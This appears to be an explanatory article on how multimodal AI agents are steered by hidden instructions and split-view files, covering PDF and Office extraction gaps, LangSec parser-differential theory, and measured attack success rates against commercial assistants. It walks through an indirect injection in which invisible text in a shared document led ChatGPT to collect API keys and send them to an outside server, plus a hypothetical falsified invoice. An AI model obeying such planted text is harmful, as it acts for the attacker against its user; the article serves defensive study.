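# Hidden instructions in documents and images read by multimodal AI agents

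## How an agent reads a file and how the file can steer it

A multimodal agent is an AI model that reads text and images and can act through tools such as email, a web browser or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). People give such agents contracts, invoices, slides and scans to process. Before the model reads a file, other software converts it into text, images or both, and the result can differ from what a person sees on the screen. An attacker who knows how they differ can write a file that looks harmless to the person but contains instructions for the model. A hidden instruction here means one that the user does not see when viewing the file normally.

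In August 2025 Michael Bargury, co-founder and chief technology officer of the Israeli security firm Zenity, demonstrated an attack that uses such a file. He presented it at that year's Black Hat security conference, according to Ynetnews' *In first, Israeli cybersecurity firm exposes ChatGPT vulnerability*. Schneier (2025) describes the steps in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*. The attacker shares a document with the victim through Google Drive. It looks like an official paper on company meeting policies, but it also contains some 300 words of instructions in type too small and pale for a person to notice. The victim, whose ChatGPT account has access to the Drive, asks for a summary of a recent meeting. ChatGPT reads the document and, instead of summarizing the meeting, searches the Drive for API keys (the passwords that programs use to access one another's services)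 and sends them to an outside server.

The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reported that only small amounts of data could leave this way, never whole documents, and that OpenAI quickly closed that particular route. Ynetnews wrote of full account takeover, which is more than this one demonstration supports, though Zenity's *AgentFlayer* lists further attacks on several assistants, some of which tampered with an assistant's memory. Zenity's label for the whole family of attacks, "0click", needs a small qualification, because the victim never has to open the document but does have to ask ChatGPT for something.

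The underlying method still worked after the fix. In September 2025, Zvika Babo of the security firm Radware reported more flaws that could let ChatGPT leak data from Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive or GitHub. OpenAI fixed them in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

### From upload to action

The service that receives a file first identifies its format, which determines how the model will read it. According to OpenAI's developer guide *File inputs*, the model receives a PDF as extracted text and an image of each page, but a Word document or slide deck as text only, without embedded pictures or charts. OpenAI's service takes at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet in a spreadsheet and adds a model-written summary. Google's *Document understanding* describes a similar distinction for Gemini, which reads PDFs by "native vision"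 and everything else as plain text.

A PDF's length can also change how an agent reads it. According to Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude*, the Claude app analyses both text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages. Someone who adds an appendix to a 95-page report may therefore unknowingly stop the model from seeing the report's images. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, observed a related change in one commercial web product, which used extracted text to answer questions about longer PDFs but not short ones.

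Next, the service converts the file by rendering it, extracting its text, or both. Rendering produces the page or picture that a person sees. Extraction recovers text for a program to use, often without rendering the file. Liu and Ming explain that these are separate paths in a PDF, and that the PDF standard does not require their results to match. The separation predates language models by decades and has legitimate uses, such as search, copying and accessibility. A parser is the part of a program that turns raw input into structured data, and security researchers use the term "parser differential" when two programs interpret the same input differently.

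Office files leave even more to the extracting program. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, breaks its work into three decisions:

- **Selection** settles which parts of the file to read. A slide show hides the speaker notes, for instance, but many extractors include them.
- **Interpretation** settles whether to apply display rules. Excel may round or scale a number for the reader while the extractor passes on the number as stored.
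- **Serialisation** settles the order in which scattered pieces of text follow one another. Li made a slide on which a person reads that a contractor indemnifies a client, and common extractors returned the same words with the parties swapped.

Li estimates that extraction costs roughly a hundredth as much as rendering a document and having a model look at it, which largely explains why extraction is the usual method. The extracted content and the rendered view can also differ in files that nobody has tampered with. Li found speaker notes in 71% of 312 real presentations, so a difference between what the audience sees and what the model receives is not in itself a sign of an attack.

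OpenAI warns developers that its service may resize an image before analyzing it. At one setting for GPT-6 Astra, the service shrinks an image 2,048 pixels square to 1,600 pixels square, then divides it into a grid of 50 by 50 patches, each 32 pixels wide. The patches become tokens, the units in which a model takes in its input. Text also becomes tokens, and Anthropic's *PDF support* estimates that a PDF page typically uses 1,500 to 3,000 of them. OpenAI's models do not process an image's original file name or metadata (data about the image stored in the file), so instructions hidden there do not reach the model through the image input. An agent with a shell could still run a program that prints the metadata and then read the output.

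The user sees the file and the answer but almost none of this processing. Liu and Ming note that products do not ordinarily display the extracted text next to the document. The resized picture and the tokens are usually not shown either. Whether the user sees the agent's intermediate steps depends on the product.

Those steps form a loop, which *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes in six stages. The agent receives its prompts, which are standing directions from the developer and a request from the user. It may fetch related material from a database, and it may reason about a plan. The model then writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the details to pass to it. Other software carries out the call, and the result goes back to the model for another round. A file can enter at the start, as an upload, or in the middle, as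 the result of a search the agent ran, which is how Bargury's document entered.

An ordinary program can keep commands and data in separate channels, but Wang and colleagues point out that an agent holds everything in a single context, the running text that the model uses to choose its next action. Markers separate the developer's directions, the user's request and the contents of a file, but the model processes them all as one sequence. Nothing in that arrangement forces the model to give a sentence from a file less authority than a sentence from the user.

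*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls such a system "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that an attacker who can steer the model can do anything that direct access to its tools would allow. A model that can only answer questions may mislead its user, and one with access to a mailbox can also send the user's files to a stranger.

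### What indirect prompt injection is

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the agent acts for the material's author instead of the user. In direct injection, the attacker types the malicious input into the prompt. Wang and colleagues collected 37 papers on prompt injection attacks up to October 2025, 20 on indirect injection and 17 on direct. The attackers hid or disguised the injected text in 27 of the 37, but an instruction in plain black type on the first page is still an injection if the agent obeys it against the user's wishes.

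Jailbreaking is a different problem from indirect injection, although the two are often discussed together. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to persuade a model to break its developer's rules, for example to get help it would normally refuse, whereas in an indirect injection the user is the victim. An indirect injection can also succeed without the agent breaking any general rule. People want agents to search a Drive and contact a server, and the harm in Bargury's case came from ChatGPT doing these things for the attacker instead of the user.

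Here, document malware means a file that exploits a bug in the program that opens it. The bug lets the attacker's code run, and fixing the bug prevents this. A file with a hidden instruction, by contrast, may be valid and open normally in every viewer. Li's crafted documents used only standard features of the Office formats, and Li excluded attacks on the parsers themselves, such as crashes. A malware scanner looking for hostile code would find none in such a file.

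The basic ideas date from 2023, though the models tested then are long out of date. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For* and showed that text planted in a web page could take over an assistant that read the page, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. A few months later, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) extended the attack to images and audio in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. They altered pictures and recordings so slightly that a person would notice little, and the open models they tested gave the attacker's chosen answer or followed the attacker's instruction later in the conversation.

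### Orders, falsehoods and changed tasks

A file can steer an agent without containing any instructions. We distinguish three effects because a defence against one may do nothing against another.

The most direct kind of hidden instruction is an order, such as one to search for keys and send them elsewhere. Orders at least have a recognisable form, so a filter can look for text that addresses the model or asks for an action unrelated to the user's request, though it will miss some.

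A file can also state a falsehood. Liu and Ming's test PDFs have false claims in the extracted text but no commands. Li did the same with Office documents, including a budget spreadsheet that displays a total of $1,000 in Excel while common extractors give the model 1,000,000. Li calls this misinformation rather than prompt injection because the file contains no instructions. The broader term "split-view file" covers both cases and means any file whose visible content differs from the content a model receives.

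Li's results suggest that falsehoods of this kind work on current products. In October 2026 Li tested five crafted documents on four chat assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot) and four coding agents, running each document ten times on each system. A trial counted as a success if the answer adopted the false reading and flagged no discrepancy. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal, was 64% overall, and the attack succeeded at least once on each of the eight systems. The budget spreadsheet misled all four chat assistants in every trial.

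Failure rates varied widely between systems. Gemini failed in all fifty trials, while Google's coding agent Antigravity failed in 22% of them. Claude's chat assistant failed in 80% and the coding agent Claude Code in 24%. Coding agents can choose how to inspect a file, but they were not consistently safer. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI both failed in more than 80% of trials. The two groups are also hard to compare directly because Li gave the chat assistants a bare request for a summary and the coding agents a specific task. Ten runs of one document establish that an effect repeats, but are weaker evidence of how many other documents would have it.

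Finally, hidden text can change what the task appears to be. Bargury's hidden text did this as well as giving an order. It falsely presented the request for a summary as a mistake and the user as a developer in a hurry, which made searching for keys seem helpful.

This is probably the hardest of the three to rule out, because agents often have good reason to let a file shape the task. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent. For example, a user may want the agent to follow a configuration file or choose an action based on a document's contents. An agent that ignored every direction in a file would avoid many attacks but couldn't do these tasks. Wang and colleagues found that many defences score well on existing tests in roughly this way, by suppressing what the agent reads, and then fail on tasks where the agent needs it.

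### An invoice with two amounts

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. An invoice arrives as a PDF that shows a total of $4,800 on the page, but the text extracted from the file gives the total as $48,000. A clerk opens the PDF, finds nothing wrong and approves it. The agent works from the extracted text and pays $48,000.

One false number in the invoice is enough for this attack to work, because the company asked the agent to pay the stated amount. The attacker does not need to add a hidden order to pay into a different account, or hidden text that makes the job look like settling an old debt instead of checking a new bill. A filter that searches the file for commands will therefore find none. The attack is not a jailbreak, because the clerk is honest. Unlike malware that exploits a bug, it can work even when the PDF viewer and the extractor both behave as their makers intended,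 as they may here.

Liu and Ming name invoices among the business documents that such files could exploit. Li judges the risk greatest when the person who inspects a file is not the one who acts on the model's output, as in this example, where the clerk sees only the page and the agent that pays may receive only the text. Sending the model an image of the page as well, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with PDFs, gives it a chance to notice that the amounts conflict. The model then has to choose between them, and the clerk will not know about the conflict unless the model mentions it.

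## LangSec: treating input as a formal language

In the invoice example, the viewer and the extractor both work as intended but get different amounts from the same file. Researchers were studying such mismatches long before language models could read invoices. In 2009, Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson began building a general theory of how programs go wrong when they read input. By 2011, Sergey Bratus of Dartmouth College and several others were working with them on what they called language-theoretic security, or LangSec.

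Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) explain in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* that the theory takes its central idea from computer science. A formal language is a set of strings, and a string can be any sequence of symbols, including the bytes of a file. The set of all valid web addresses is a formal language, as is the set of all valid PNG images. A grammar is a finite set of rules that determines which strings belong to a language. A recogniser is a procedure that accepts or rejects an input according to a stated grammar.

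Programmers seldom think of their own input-handling code as a recogniser. They may write a few checks by hand and move on once the program works on ordinary files. The LangSec group argues that this code is still a recogniser, because it accepts some inputs and rejects others. Nobody has written down which inputs it accepts, and it often accepts more than the programmer assumed. On its website, the group blames this ad hoc way of handling input for the Internet's "insecurity epidemic".

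### The Chomsky hierarchy

Some languages are harder to recognise than others. In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky sorted grammars into levels, each of which includes the simpler ones. The table below splits his context-free level in two because the deterministic context-free languages matter for security.

| Level | A small example | What a recogniser needs |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | "ab" repeated any number of times | A fixed number of internal states |
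| Deterministic context-free | Properly nested brackets, such as ([]()) | States and a stack |
| Context-free | Palindromes, such as abba | States, a stack and the ability to guess |
| Context-sensitive | Equal runs of three letters, such as aabbcc | Working memory in proportion to the input |
| Unrestricted | Computer programs that eventually stop | Unlimited memory, and possibly unlimited time |

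To check repetitions of "ab", a program only has to track which letter should come next. Brackets can nest to any depth, so the program must store every bracket that is still open. It can do this with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when the matching closing bracket arrives. Palindromes are harder because nothing marks the middle, where the program should stop adding letters to the stack and start removing them.

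At the top level, a recogniser may never reach an answer. Anyone can run a program to see whether it stops, but one still running after a year might stop the next day. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Computer scientists call a question undecidable when no procedure can always answer it correctly in finite time.

A recogniser that is too weak for its language will make mistakes. SQL, the language programs use to query databases, allows queries inside other queries. Several tools for catching malicious queries relied on finite-state models, which cannot follow unlimited nesting. Sassaman and colleagues found such nesting in four places in the grammar of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, although one research team had argued that it did not arise in practice.

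### Proving that two parsers agree

Security often depends on two programs reading a file in the same way. One program checks the file and another acts on it, and the check does little good if the second program interprets the file differently. If the two parsers are D₁ and D₂, then D₁(x) should equal D₂(x) for every file x that an attacker could supply, and any case where they differ is called a parser differential.

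Testing can uncover a differential, but no number of passed tests can rule one out. That requires a proof, and ideally a general method for deciding whether any two grammars describe the same language. Such a method exists for regular and deterministic context-free languages, but none can exist for context-free languages in general, because the problem is undecidable. This is the main reason *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, advises designers to keep input formats deterministic context-free or simpler.

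The theorem is narrower than some LangSec writing implies. It rules out a method that can check whether any two grammars agree, but someone may still prove that a particular pair does. Two programs that run the same parser code in the same way will agree, however complicated the format is. Sassaman and colleagues write that no "80/20" engineering approximation is possible for undecidable problems, but undecidability alone does not imply this.

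The method for simpler languages compares grammars, so it doesn't work for two parsers written by hand without one. Even for deterministic context-free grammars, Momot and colleagues call the known procedure "hardly practical" for software developers. A closely related question, whether one language lies wholly inside another, remains undecidable for these grammars. That question matters to anyone who puts a filter in front of an older program, because the older program should be able to handle everything the filter accepts.

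A bigger difficulty for split-view files is that two parsers can accept exactly the same inputs and still interpret them differently. Sassaman and colleagues give the example of web addresses that carry named values. The general standard for web addresses does not specify what to do when a name appears twice, so two programs may both accept the address but one may use the first value and the other the last.

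*Seventy Years of Parsing*, presented by Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith at the LangSec workshop in May 2026, separates these two kinds of agreement. Two grammars are equivalent if they accept the same strings, and structurally equivalent if they also break each string into the same parts. Although structural equivalence is the stricter condition, it is easier to check, and is decidable for all context-free grammars. Checking it still would not settle the case of the repeated name, because two programs can divide the address identically and then choose different values.

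### Shotgun parsers and weird machines

A differential involves two programs, but LangSec also describes faults that can arise in a single program. In *Shotgun parsers in the cross-hairs*, Bratus and Patterson (2012) use "shotgun parser" for code that scatters its input checks through the code that processes the input. Such a program may act on the first half of a file before a check finds an error in the second half. By then, according to Momot and colleagues, the program's state is hard to predict. The code is also hard to review, because at any given line a reviewer may not know whether an earlier line has checked the data.

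A weird machine is the unintended computation that an attacker can control with crafted input. Suppose a program copies data into a space too small for it. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which may include a record of what the program should do next. An attacker who chooses the excess data can then choose the next step, and perhaps many after it. The faulty software has become a machine that runs the input as a kind of program.

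A parser differential can occur without the bad organisation of a shotgun parser or the unplanned behaviour of a weird machine. The invoice's viewer and extractor could each check the whole file before using any of it, execute no unplanned instructions, and still produce different amounts.

### One certificate, two names

The classic LangSec example of a differential comes from X.509 certificates, which identify websites. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate that ties the bank's domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. This works only if the authority and the browser read the same name.

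*PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009) found that programs sometimes read the same name in a certificate differently, because they used different rules for where text ends. Some programs store the length of the text and read that many characters. Others follow the convention of the C programming language and read until they reach a special "null" character. Certificates store the length, but the software of the time did not always reject a null inside a name.

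As a result, an authority could read a full name containing a null, find that it belonged to a domain the applicant controlled, and sign the certificate. A vulnerable browser stopped reading at the null and treated the certificate as PayPal's. The applicant could then impersonate PayPal to anyone using that browser. The signature offered no protection because the attack didn't alter the certificate after the authority signed it.

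This was one of more than twenty differentials that the three researchers demonstrated between certificate libraries, according to Momot and colleagues. In *Interesting fun with Verisign and X.509 by Kaminsky, Patterson, Sassaman*, Sassaman (2011) recalled that the major companies affected had fixed most of the problems before the researchers' 2009 Black Hat talk. A formal paper followed in 2010. Sassaman considered the method more important than the individual findings. In this method, an investigator gives two programs the same input, writes out each program's interpretation as a tree of parts and compares the trees. Any difference may point to a mistake in one of the programs or an ambiguity in the standard.

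At LangSec (2026), Justin Applegate and Andreas Kellas presented a tool that generates files in pickle, a format Python programmers use to save data and machine learning models. The tool compares how Python's three built-in pickle modules handle each file. It found 14 new discrepancies, four of which could let a malicious file past security scanners such as those on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models.

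A differential in Android phones had a similar effect to the one involving certificates. One component verified the signature on an app package and another installed the app, but the two interpreted the package differently. An attacker could therefore install contents that the first component had not verified. Part of the eventual fix was to use the same parser for both jobs.

### What LangSec prescribes

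LangSec's first recommendation is to use the simplest input language that will do the job. Sassaman and colleagues treat computing power as a privilege, like access to a private file, which a program should not grant to strangers without need. Momot and colleagues' rule of thumb for formats with nested parts is that a part's meaning may depend on the parts that enclose it, but not on something elsewhere in the document. The TrueType font format allows much more, because its fonts can contain small programs that adjust the shapes of letters. In 2013 the researcher Julia Wolf presented an attack in which one of these programs altered the memory of the operating system's core.

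*CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) applies the same advice to AI agents. It defines a language for messages between agents that stays deterministic context-free even when the agents add vocabulary. An agent that reads ordinary prose has no comparable grammar for its input.

Programs should also recognise the whole input before they process any of it. A keynote at the security conference TROOPERS (2015) included the advice to wait even if this means scanning a message to its end. Momot and colleagues want programmers to generate the recogniser from a written grammar, and to reject faulty input rather than repair it. For instance, a program should not add a missing end marker, or discard the bad part of a file and keep the rest. They blame the popularity of PDF and Flash among attackers on software designed to make such corrections.

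Finally, programs that exchange data need equivalent recognisers. Patterson's Dejector, a 2005 tool, shows one way to get them. It protects a database by accepting only queries with the same structure as known good queries. Dejector takes its rules from PostgreSQL's grammar, so the tool and the database use the same grammar to parse a query. However, each copy of Dejector works with only one version of the database's parser.

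A security product with its own parser adds another chance that the same input will be interpreted in different ways. Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham showed this in 1998 for systems that monitor network traffic for attacks. An attacker could send traffic that the monitor and the target computer reassembled differently, so the monitor missed the attack.

The best numerical evidence for these prescriptions comes from Momot and colleagues, who examined all 47 security flaws reported between January 2015 and June 2016 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They judged that LangSec's methods would have prevented 35 of them. They attributed 13 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to the processing of invalid input. However, they were promoting the approach, and they made these judgements in hindsight about a single library. They attributed none of the flaws to an input language above the deterministic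 context-free level, so the survey is decent evidence for checking input first but almost none for the importance of the Chomsky hierarchy.

Researchers also disagree about how much LangSec covers. In *Secure input handling*, Poll divides input flaws into buggy parsing, where a program mishandles a file, and unintended parsing, where a program correctly interprets input as a command, though that input should never have reached it. SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database query, belongs to the second group. Poll recommends LangSec for buggy parsing but prefers types for injection. Types are labels in the program's code that record what kind of data something is and how far to trust it. Sassaman and colleagues count injection as a LangSec problem too, and Dejector was their answer to it.

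In another paper at the 2026 workshop, J Peter Brady and Sean Smith write that the overhead of full validation at every boundary between functions also deters adoption. Their tool is meant to reduce this overhead by rechecking data only where the program has changed it.

### The dispute over Postel's rule

LangSec insists on rejecting invalid input, which conflicts with one of the Internet's oldest design rules. Jon Postel, who edited many of the early Internet standards, advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. A version of the rule appears in the 1980 specification of TCP, the protocol that carries much of the Internet's traffic.

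Sassaman and colleagues object that the rule improves compatibility but makes parsing less consistent. Ten programs that try to parse a slightly malformed message may interpret it in different ways. Attackers can look for messages that produce these differences.

One reason for tolerance is that different people write programs that have to work together, and according to the 1980 specification, they may interpret even a careful standard differently. If every program rejected whatever its author considered an error, many programs could not communicate. Another reason is that standards change. A 1989 version of the rule gives the example of a program written to handle four error codes that receives a fifth. The program should not fail just because someone has extended the standard.

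Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012), in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, accept much of this and credit the rule with helping to make the Internet "generally interoperable". They also point out that the 1989 version tells programmers to assume that the network is full of malevolent senders, so Postel's rule was never meant as advice to trust strangers. They propose the amendment "Be definite about what you accept."

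Under this amendment, a program can still tolerate the unknown error code. The code has a fixed length, so an unfamiliar value does not change how the program reads the rest of the message. A wrong length field is more dangerous because the program then looks for everything after it in the wrong place. Under the 1980 specification, programs should overlook technical errors only "where the meaning is still clear", and Sassaman and colleagues argue that the meaning of a faulty message can be clear only if the format is easy to parse. They agree with the software engineer Eric Allman, who had called for applying the rule in moderation, but think this is possible only with simple formats.

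It is hard to know how much of the Internet's success came from programs tolerating faulty input, because we can't test how it would have developed with stricter ones. The incentive for tolerance is clearer. A PDF viewer that refuses slightly damaged files looks broken beside one that opens them, even if refusing is safer. When a program must support someone else's faulty software, Momot and colleagues suggest amending the specification to allow that particular fault, which is a sensible compromise. Other programs can then handle the fault in the same way, whereas workarounds developed separately are likely to differ.

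### Where real formats fall

Lucas and colleagues classified common formats using an expanded version of the hierarchy. Web addresses are regular. JSON, a text format for structured data, is deterministic context-free. PNG images and ASN.1, the notation behind X.509 certificates, are context-sensitive but not context-free. ZIP archives are not context-free either, and whether they are context-sensitive is an open question. PDF is not even context-sensitive.

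Length fields account for much of this. In a format that consists of a number followed by that many letters, "3aaa" is valid and "2aaa" is not. No context-free grammar can describe such a format if the number can be arbitrarily large. In real files the number usually has a maximum, which technically makes many of these formats finite and therefore regular. One could in principle check a file against a list of every valid file, but Lucas and colleagues note that the list would have more entries than the universe has atoms.

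A format high in the hierarchy can still be fast to parse. In 2017 other researchers defined the calc-regular languages, which extend regular languages with the ability to read a number and then exactly that many items. This class covers ASN.1, and PNG apart from its checksums (numbers that reveal accidental damage). Parsing time for a calc-regular language grows linearly with input length, whereas the known bound for context-sensitive grammars in general grows exponentially. Fast parsing does not guarantee that two parsers are easy to compare, however. The popular parsing expression grammars also allow fast parsing, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether two of them are equivalent.

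LangSec's limit of deterministic context-free languages is therefore awkward in practice. It excludes PNG, the certificate format, and most other formats that use length fields. Its supporters also disagree about which formats meet it. Momot and colleagues list Google's Protocol Buffers, a compact format for exchanging data, among those that designers can keep within the limit, but Lucas and colleagues place it outside the context-free languages altogether. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the Chomsky hierarchy "does not accurately capture the data formats we have designed".

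PDF is an extreme case under any of these schemes. A PDF contains a table of positions that directs the parser to different places in the file, and it can also contain fonts, images and JavaScript programs, each with its own format. What counts as "valid" is also a choice. A parser can check that a script follows JavaScript's grammar, but whether the script will run without an error is undecidable. No general method can therefore prove that any two PDF parsers accept the same files. Such a proof would not have protected the company in the invoice example, because its viewer and extractor both accepted the file.

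## PDFs whose extracted text differs from the page

A PDF viewer can show different text from what an extractor returns, even when the file is valid, because the two read the file differently. The viewer follows drawing instructions. An instruction might place a particular shape, called a glyph, from a particular font at a particular point on the page. Drawing a glyph doesn't require identifying the letter it represents, so the viewer can draw letters and chess symbols in the same way.

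An extractor has to convert the code for each glyph into a character in Unicode, the standard that gives every letter and symbol its own number. It does this with information that the viewer does not use for drawing. A font in a PDF can include a table that lists the character for each code. If the table is missing, the extractor may work from the name of the glyph, and if that fails too, it may treat the code itself as a character number. Liu and Ming note that extractors resolve the ambiguities at each of these fallbacks differently.

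A PDF can also contain replacement text for a passage. This helps when the drawn version is awkward to read aloud or search, for instance because a word breaks across two lines. Replacement text has been part of the format since PDF 1.4, according to the PDF Association's *Document interchange*. Programs don't have to use it, but Adobe's reference manual, in a copy hosted by VeryPDF, warns that some may use it and ignore everything it covers.

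The PDF format allows extracted text to differ from the page, and this is publicly known. In 2016 Andrew Kirkpatrick of Adobe asked the company's PDF and font experts about it and reported that drawing instructions are "not (necessarily) directly connected to Unicode code points". The current edition of the PDF standard, ISO (2020), passed its periodic review in 2026, so a requirement for the extracted text to match the page does not seem close.

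A PDF's extracted text sometimes differs from the page by accident. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* describes a real PDF whose character table mapped some capital letters to lowercase ones. The page showed "COVID-19" and "SUV", but the text layer contained "COvID-19" and "SUv". The consortium, which works on accessible publishing, found about 175 such errors. A second extraction tool returned the same faulty text, so the fault was in the file. Tools that read images of the pages got the words right.

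### Four families of differences

In June 2026, Liu and Ming published a systematic search for such differences. They started from a machine-readable description of the PDF format and had a language model suggest places where two reasonable programs might behave differently. They then tested these suggestions by running files through several open-source PDF engines. Of 532 groups of files, 154 produced some difference between engines, and 72 produced a difference in the extracted text.

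Many of those 72 had the same cause, so Liu and Ming merged the duplicates and kept cases where the page looked stable but the extracted text differed from it. This left 25 "extraction gaps", which they sorted into four families. They found no close counterpart in earlier work for 14 of the gaps, and they do not present the list as complete.

| Family | Gaps | What a person sees | What an extractor may return |
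|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced text | 3 | The visible wording | Different wording in its place |
| Text present but not shown | 11 | A page without the added words | The page's text plus the added words |
| Changed reading order | 3 | Words in their normal order | The same words in another order |
| Fonts decoded differently | 8 | Ordinary letters | Other characters, garbled text or nothing |

Only one kind of mismatch between a PDF's extracted text and its page depends on hidden text. The hidden words may be transparent, covered, too small to read or on a layer that the viewer does not display. In *Invisible Ink*, a talk for the PDF Association, Wermelinger (2025) used the automated screening of job applications as an example of this problem.

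Replaced text adds no hidden words to the page. In one of Liu and Ming's illustrations, a person reads "SAFE" and the extractor returns "FRAUD". A filter that removes invisible text would find nothing to remove, because the false word exists only in the information the file provides for extraction.

Reading order can differ because a PDF may draw the parts of a page in any sequence. Apryse, which makes PDF software, warns in *Extracting text from a PDF on Server/Desktop* that the standard does not define a reading order for extraction. A typical PDF does not mark where sentences and paragraphs begin, so each toolmaker has to devise its own method. The PDF Association shows a page that visibly contains the phrase "final check", but searching for it in Acrobat and most other tools finds nothing. If the order changes, a model may match a correct amount with the wrong supplier.

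When a PDF leaves out font information that text extractors normally use, viewers usually still display the right letters, but extractors have to infer them and produce different results. These errors mostly corrupt short pieces of text already on the page, whereas replaced text lets an attacker supply whole sentences. Even so, a changed name or invoice number can do a lot of damage.

Some of the font-related gaps depend on incomplete files that viewers accept, the kind of tolerance LangSec's supporters criticize. A stricter program could reject those files. But PDF legitimately allows replaced text, undisplayed text and text drawn in any order, so rejecting invalid files would leave most of the 25 gaps open.

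### When the two readings agree

It would be too strict to demand that the page and the extracted text match character for character. A stray capital letter is usually harmless, and so is a different line break. Liu and Ming instead define agreement in terms of claims. Let V be the set of claims that a person can see in a document, and let X be the set of claims in the text from a particular extractor. Let R be the claims that are material, meaning that they could change the result of the task. The security property has two parts:

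- **Soundness:** the extracted text adds no material claim that is absent from the page or contradicts it. In symbols, X ∩ R ⊆ V.
- **Completeness:** the extracted text omits no material claim that is on the page. In symbols, V ∩ R ⊆ X.

This notation slightly simplifies Liu and Ming's and applies to pages with no contradictions. If both conditions hold, X ∩ R = V ∩ R, so a person and a model have the same material facts.

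The invoice fails soundness because "the total is $48,000" is in X but not in V, and it fails completeness because "the total is $4,800" is in V but not in X. Adding an undisplayed paragraph to an otherwise faithful document would break only soundness. An extractor that dropped a contract's termination clause and changed nothing else would break only completeness.

This requirement is looser than LangSec's condition that two parsers return identical results, but it is harder to check. A program can compare two strings, but someone has to decide which claims are material, and that depends on the task. A wrong postcode matters to a courier, for example, but may not matter in a summary of a contract. To decide which claims were material, Liu and Ming prepared documents with known facts or answers and counted a claim as material if it changed one of them.

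They test the same property in both the extracted text and the model's answer. A model could leave out a false claim it received, or make something up even when the extracted text was accurate. Testing the text and the answer separately shows where an error began.

### Sixteen PDF tools

To test the extraction stage, Liu and Ming made 25 one-page PDFs, one for each gap, and ran them through 16 PDF tools. Each PDF contained a harmless marker that showed which reading a tool had returned. Every gap produced a difference in at least one tool, and every tool was affected.

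Ten of the tools both draw pages and extract text, so Liu and Ming could compare each tool's extracted text with the page it drew. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest mismatches of the ten, with nine. PDFium, the engine Chrome uses to display PDFs, had 22. Acrobat's text export failed on several of the other 16 files, but Liu and Ming counted those failures separately from mismatches.

Comparing each program with itself shows a limit of using the same parser for both jobs, which helped Android. A PDF program can parse a file once and still extract text that contradicts the page it displays, because it produces the text and the page image from different parts of the file.

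The other six tools only supply text to later software, such as a system that answers questions about documents. Their number of gaps ranged from 10 for LlamaParse to 20 for PyPDF. All six returned the wrong text when a font came with a false character table, but none returned the wrong text when a passage had replacement text, apparently because they ignore that feature. Five of the ten drawing programs used it. Using replacement text may make a tool better for blind readers, but it also gives an attacker another way to change what a model receives.

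### Seven commercial services

A wrong extraction becomes a problem for the user only if the model repeats it. Liu and Ming therefore made a second set of 36 test documents, which covered all 25 gaps and used 11 of them in two ways. Each document came with an ordinary request, either to summarise the short news story it contained or to answer a simple question whose answer was in the text. An attack succeeded if the model presented the false claim as part of the document or gave the false answer, but not if it only warned about hidden text.

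The main tests covered models from seven companies that in March 2026 accepted PDFs through an official API, the interface other programs use. Liu and Ming sent each document ten times and counted a service as exposed to a gap if the attack worked at least once. They also tested the companies' web chat products by hand.

| Model | Company | Gaps exposed through the API, of 25 | Gaps exposed in web chat, of 25 |
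|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 21 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | xAI | 17 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen-Long | Alibaba | 17 | 13 (using Qwen 3.5) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 15 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | Zhipu | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | Google | 12 | 0 |

Counting the attack as successful if it worked even once in ten trials made little difference to the results. Of the 169 combinations of gap, task and service in which it worked at all, 161 had at least eight successes out of ten. With so few trials, the exact rates are uncertain, and even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 72%.

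Liu and Ming also removed the gap between the extracted text and the visible page from each document, leaving the page and the request unchanged. They ran these clean versions five times on each of the seven services, 1,260 runs in total, and the false claim or answer never appeared. The models were therefore not just guessing the planted answers or making the same mistakes on ordinary PDFs.

The numbers in the table don't rank the services by risk, because an attacker needs only one gap that works. A service with 12 gaps may be as easy to fool in practice as one with 21. The services also had different weaknesses, so a defence that suits one may do little for another. Ten of Gemini's 12 gaps involved text that was present but not shown, whereas Qwen-Long was the service fooled by all three changes of reading order.

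### Why the software before the model matters

Results across models suggest that most of the exposure comes from the ingestion software, which converts an uploaded file into the model's input. Liu and Ming repeated the API tests on two more Anthropic models, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7. Haiku is small and cheap and Opus is much more capable, but both were exposed to the same 15 gaps as Sonnet 4.6. If the result depended mainly on how well a model reasons about a suspicious document, the three models would probably differ on at least a few gaps.

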